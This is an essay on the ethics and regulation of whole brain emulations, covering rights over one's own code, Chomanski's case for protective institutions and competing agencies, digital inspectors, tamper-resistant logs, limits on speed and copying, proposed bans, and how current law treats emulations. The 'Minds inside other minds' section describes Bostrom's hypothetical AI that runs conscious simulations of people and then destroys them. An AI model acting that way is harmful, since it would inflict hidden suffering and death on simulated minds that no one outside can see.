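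George Dvorsky, who reported on Sandberg's talk for Gizmodo, proposed in 2010 that emulations should have a right to full access to their own code and a right not to have it changed against their will. Access alone wouldn't help Ines much, because she would be looking at about 10¹⁵ connection strengths, and if the edit had worked, she wouldn't want to find anything wrong. Comparing her with an earlier checkpoint would reveal the change more reliably, if someone other than the firm held the checkpoint.

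### Minds inside other minds

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds it creates within its own thinking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI that learns about human psychology by running detailed simulations of people, then destroys the simulations when they are no longer useful. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, the AI could kill huge numbers of simulated people without doing anything visible from outside.

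Bostrom and Shulman give a less sinister example. A digital actor could permissibly play a character in pain, as human actors do. But a digital "method actor" might model the character so thoroughly that the model itself suffered, while the actor felt fine. In that case, asking the actor how she felt would not reveal the suffering.

Nobody worries about the people that humans imagine, because a human brain presumably lacks the capacity to simulate a second brain in any detail. A faithful emulation would have the same limits, so Ines couldn't commit a mind crime by daydreaming, though she could mistreat another emulation if someone gave her a computer to run it on. The more likely danger is that a much larger AI would run emulations like Ines as part of its own thinking.

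Bostrom and Shulman conclude that regulations may need to monitor and restrict what happens in the private thoughts of AIs. This would be thought policing if applied to a human-sized mind. But if a process inside an AI is itself a working brain emulation, the AI's claim to privacy over it seems about as strong as a parent's claim to privacy over what happens to a child at home.

### Chomanski's argument about institutions

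In each of these cases, Ines depends on somebody who doesn't have to treat her well. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from Vrousalis. Ines is vulnerable to the operator if only he can supply something she needs to flourish and he is free to withhold it. She currently depends on him even to keep thinking. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Ines would be less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what she needs, if she needed it less, or if rules limited the operator's discretion.

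Chomanski then asks whether it is wrong to create someone so vulnerable. In his example, a genie offers Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. But the genie will also hide a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar change her moods, personality and intelligence, or kill her, at any time in her life.

Chomanski thinks accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, but clearly wrong if people there enjoy making others suffer. The child is in Balthasar's power in both cases, but people can be expected to use such power differently. Chomanski concludes that whether we may create emulations depends largely on which institutions would restrain the people around them.

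One could object that it is bad to live at another person's mercy even if he is kind. Chomanski grants that such prolonged vulnerability would be bad for an adult, other things being equal. His example suggests only that a good life can make the vulnerability worth accepting. That seems right, but the case for creating emulations then depends on their lives being good, which nobody outside the computer can easily check.

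The obvious institutions would license and monitor the people who create emulations, and punish those who abuse their power. Chomanski worries that licensers and inspectors are ordinary people too. Firms would try to capture a licensing board if licences were valuable. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and official investigations on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. He also doubts that voters would care much how well a government looked after emulations.

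This scepticism goes a little further than the evidence. Those studies don't show that children would be just as safe if abusing them were legal. Even a weak inspectorate can catch careless firms, which may cause more of the suffering than cruel ones do.

Chomanski proposes competition instead. Emulations who earn money would pay agencies to protect them, and could switch agencies if theirs did badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes. An agency would want to find mistreated emulations because each one would be a potential customer, and it might search for secret laboratories, for example by monitoring energy use.

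Competition helps only if Ines can pay and leave. In Hanson's economy, she earns little more than the cost of her hardware, while the firm could afford to bribe her agency to ignore mistreatment. A copy that lives for an hour has no time to compare agencies. Moving an emulation to another computer also means copying its file and deleting the original. If the firm secretly kept the original, it would still have a copy of Ines after she left.

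Chomanski suggests signing the contract before the scan in cases where the emulation would be the same person as the original. This would solve part of the problem, but the contract would have to cover every instance ever started from her file, including those that could not ask for help.

Emulated animals couldn't hire anyone to represent them, so Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse, and perhaps in abuse occurring. He suggests that laboratories' liability insurers might help keep this incentive in check. Insurers might be the more useful part of the scheme, because they could refuse to cover a laboratory that didn't let them inspect its computers.

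### Inspecting the computers

Bostrom and Shulman think that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. The simplest inspection would compare a data centre's electricity use with the work it reports. That could expose a large number of unregistered instances, but the extra electricity might also have been used to render a film, and electricity readings wouldn't show whether an emulation was in pain.

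Inspecting powerful computers closely enough to find mistreated minds would threaten their owners' privacy. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest a digital inspector with full access to the machine. Like Hanson's auditing spur, it would report only whether it had found a crime and forget everything else. Its makers could publish its source code so that anyone could check how it worked.

Inspectors that report only yes or no and then forget what they saw would protect privacy very well, but their answers would be a poor basis for a prosecution. Suppose they visit 100,000 computers, 100 of which contain a mistreated emulation, and give the right answer 99 per cent of the time. They would find 99 of the real cases but also accuse 999 innocent owners, so only about one accusation in eleven would be correct. An inspector could not explain its answer afterwards, and an identical copy sent for a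 second opinion might well make the same mistake. It would be better to seal the evidence for a court to open, although this would protect privacy less.

The firm could also do to the inspector what the manager in the earlier example did to Ines. If the inspector runs on the firm's computer, an operator can restart it every time it reports a crime, until it happens to miss the evidence. The inspector therefore has to run on hardware the firm can't control. And if the inspector is itself conscious, ending or resetting it after every visit raises the same questions as ending any other short-lived worker copy.

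Encryption could prevent inspectors of any kind from seeing how an emulation is treated. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg proposes encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware, along with strict privacy and legal protection for emulations or ownership of the machines they run on. These measures would protect Ines from thieves and spies if she held the encryption key, but if the operator held it, the encryption would hide whatever he did to her.

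### Records and saved witnesses

A tamper-resistant chip could log every start, stop, save and rollback, along with the speed of each run. Investigators could then add up the subjective hours and compare them with the hours the firm had declared. If the firm said it had trained Ines for 30 days but the log showed a hundred 30-day runs, investigators would know about the other 99, even though Ines herself did not know about them.

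The log would take little storage, but it wouldn't capture how those days felt. The chip could also record activity in the parts of the model that correspond to pain. A thousand numbers per subjective second, at eight bytes each, would come to about 29 megabytes per subjective hour, a tiny fraction of a full save. Investigators shouldn't fill any gaps by running the same inputs again, since that would repeat any suffering. Such a record would also contain extremely private information, and an operator who could tamper with the chip could falsify the record.

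If the firm had to save a full checkpoint of each instance before ending her, it would preserve witnesses as well as records, because someone could later wake Friday's Ines and ask her what happened. But saving all 2,000 hour-long instances from one working day would take 16 million terabytes. The firm could instead save a random 20, as long as the operator couldn't know which. The chance that the sample included at least one victim would be 64 per cent if he mistreated 100 of the 2,000, but only 1 per cent if he mistreated one.

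An emulation saved as a witness can testify only if somebody eventually runs her. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to run from time to time. For witnesses, a reasonable minimum would be a fixed interview date and money set aside for the interview. Until then, the file would still need protection from theft, and some witnesses would rather be erased than wait.

### Limits on speed and copying

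In the talk that Gizmodo reports, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can interact properly with people outside. Such a right would end Ines's isolation and bring her back within reach of human inspectors. It would give her a chance to complain to someone the firm didn't control, though it wouldn't detect mistreatment by itself.

How much an emulation is slowed down by calls to people outside depends on how often she makes them. Suppose she runs at 1,000 times normal speed, but slows to normal speed for an hour after each subjective week to talk to her sister. The week takes ten minutes of clock time and the call takes an hour, so her average speed falls to about 145 times normal. With one call per subjective year, it would fall by only about 10 per cent, to about 900 times normal. Firms would notice the time lost to weekly calls, and would prefer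 emulations with no living relatives.

Hanson quoted Sandberg's question and Dvorsky's list of rights in his Overcoming Bias post *Random Rights Are Bad*. This right could harm Ines if it forced her to slow down. If everyone she cares about is also an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, slowing down would isolate her from them. A right to slow down on request would avoid this, but an operator could roll her back each time she asked, so enforcing the right would require an independent log of her requests.

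Limits on copying would reduce how much abuse one person could commit. Bostrom and Shulman argue for regulating how digital minds reproduce, partly because firms and states might create them without the affection that parents usually have for their children. A limit on the number of instances would be easy to evade, because one instance at 1,000 times normal speed lives through as many hours as a thousand at normal speed. Limiting total subjective hours would make more sense, but that again requires honest records.

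A country that imposed such limits alone would also face the foreign competition that Shulman describes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might limit the political power of copies made illegally in large numbers. This would discourage people from mass-producing voters, but it would also partly penalize the copies, who did not choose to be created.

### Banning emulations altogether

Metzinger proposes preventing mistreatment by not building conscious machines at all. In a 2003 passage quoted by Gizmodo, he says the first ones would have no political lobby and no representatives on any ethics committee. Schwitzgebel and Garza say we should avoid designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude emulations until philosophers agreed about consciousness, which they may never do.

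A ban would make inspection simpler, because an inspector would only need to establish that an emulation was running, not judge how it felt. But it would also prevent any benefits that emulation might offer, including fewer experiments on living animals and a longer life for people who want one. Chomanski objects that a ban could also create a black market run by unscrupulous people.

Chomanski's objection to a moratorium is strongest once a working human scan exists, because a single stolen file is then enough to run an emulation in secret. Before that, a team would need expensive scanning equipment and a large staff, and Chomanski points out that projects of that size are hard to keep secret. A moratorium is therefore much more likely to work if governments agree on it before the first working scan is made.

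A narrower ban would allow only digital minds whose feelings we could infer from how they work. An emulation of a healthy adult would be the best candidate. If replacing neurons one at a time preserves experience, as Chalmers argues, the brain activity that accompanies suffering in humans should also accompany it in the emulation. Software could monitor for that activity and steer the emulation away from it.

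This rule would be safer than letting anyone build anything, but it depends on an argument that many experts reject. It would also block the usual way of developing a healthy emulation, because engineers would first have to run faulty versions, which might suffer in ways that no healthy brain does.

### What existing law covers

Animal research laws would give an emulated mouse no protection. Britain's licensing rules under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 apply only to living animals, and the American Animal Welfare Act covers only certain warm-blooded animals. An emulated mouse is neither alive nor warm-blooded.

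The British Act and the European Union's Directive 2010/63 require scientists to use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. An emulated mouse would presumably count as such a method, so both laws would encourage laboratories to use one, but neither limits what a scientist may do to it.

American federal rules on human research define a human subject as "a living individual". Ines would have trouble meeting that definition too. If the person she was copied from had survived the scan, the rules might protect that person, since the firm would be studying private information about her, but the most likely kind of scan kills the person scanned.

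Several American states have also passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

No court has had to decide whether these laws cover an emulated human. Ines's lawyer could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, since she grew up with it. A judge might accept that, but seems more likely to classify her as an AI because she runs on a computer. In Idaho and North Dakota, the firm could also argue that she is an inanimate object.

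Without personhood, Ines probably couldn't own the hardware she runs on, as Sandberg proposes, or sign a contract with one of Chomanski's protection agencies. A law against cruelty could still give her some protection, because it doesn't require the victim to be a person. Every American state punishes cruelty to dogs without treating them as persons, and a state could likewise make it a crime to torture an emulation.
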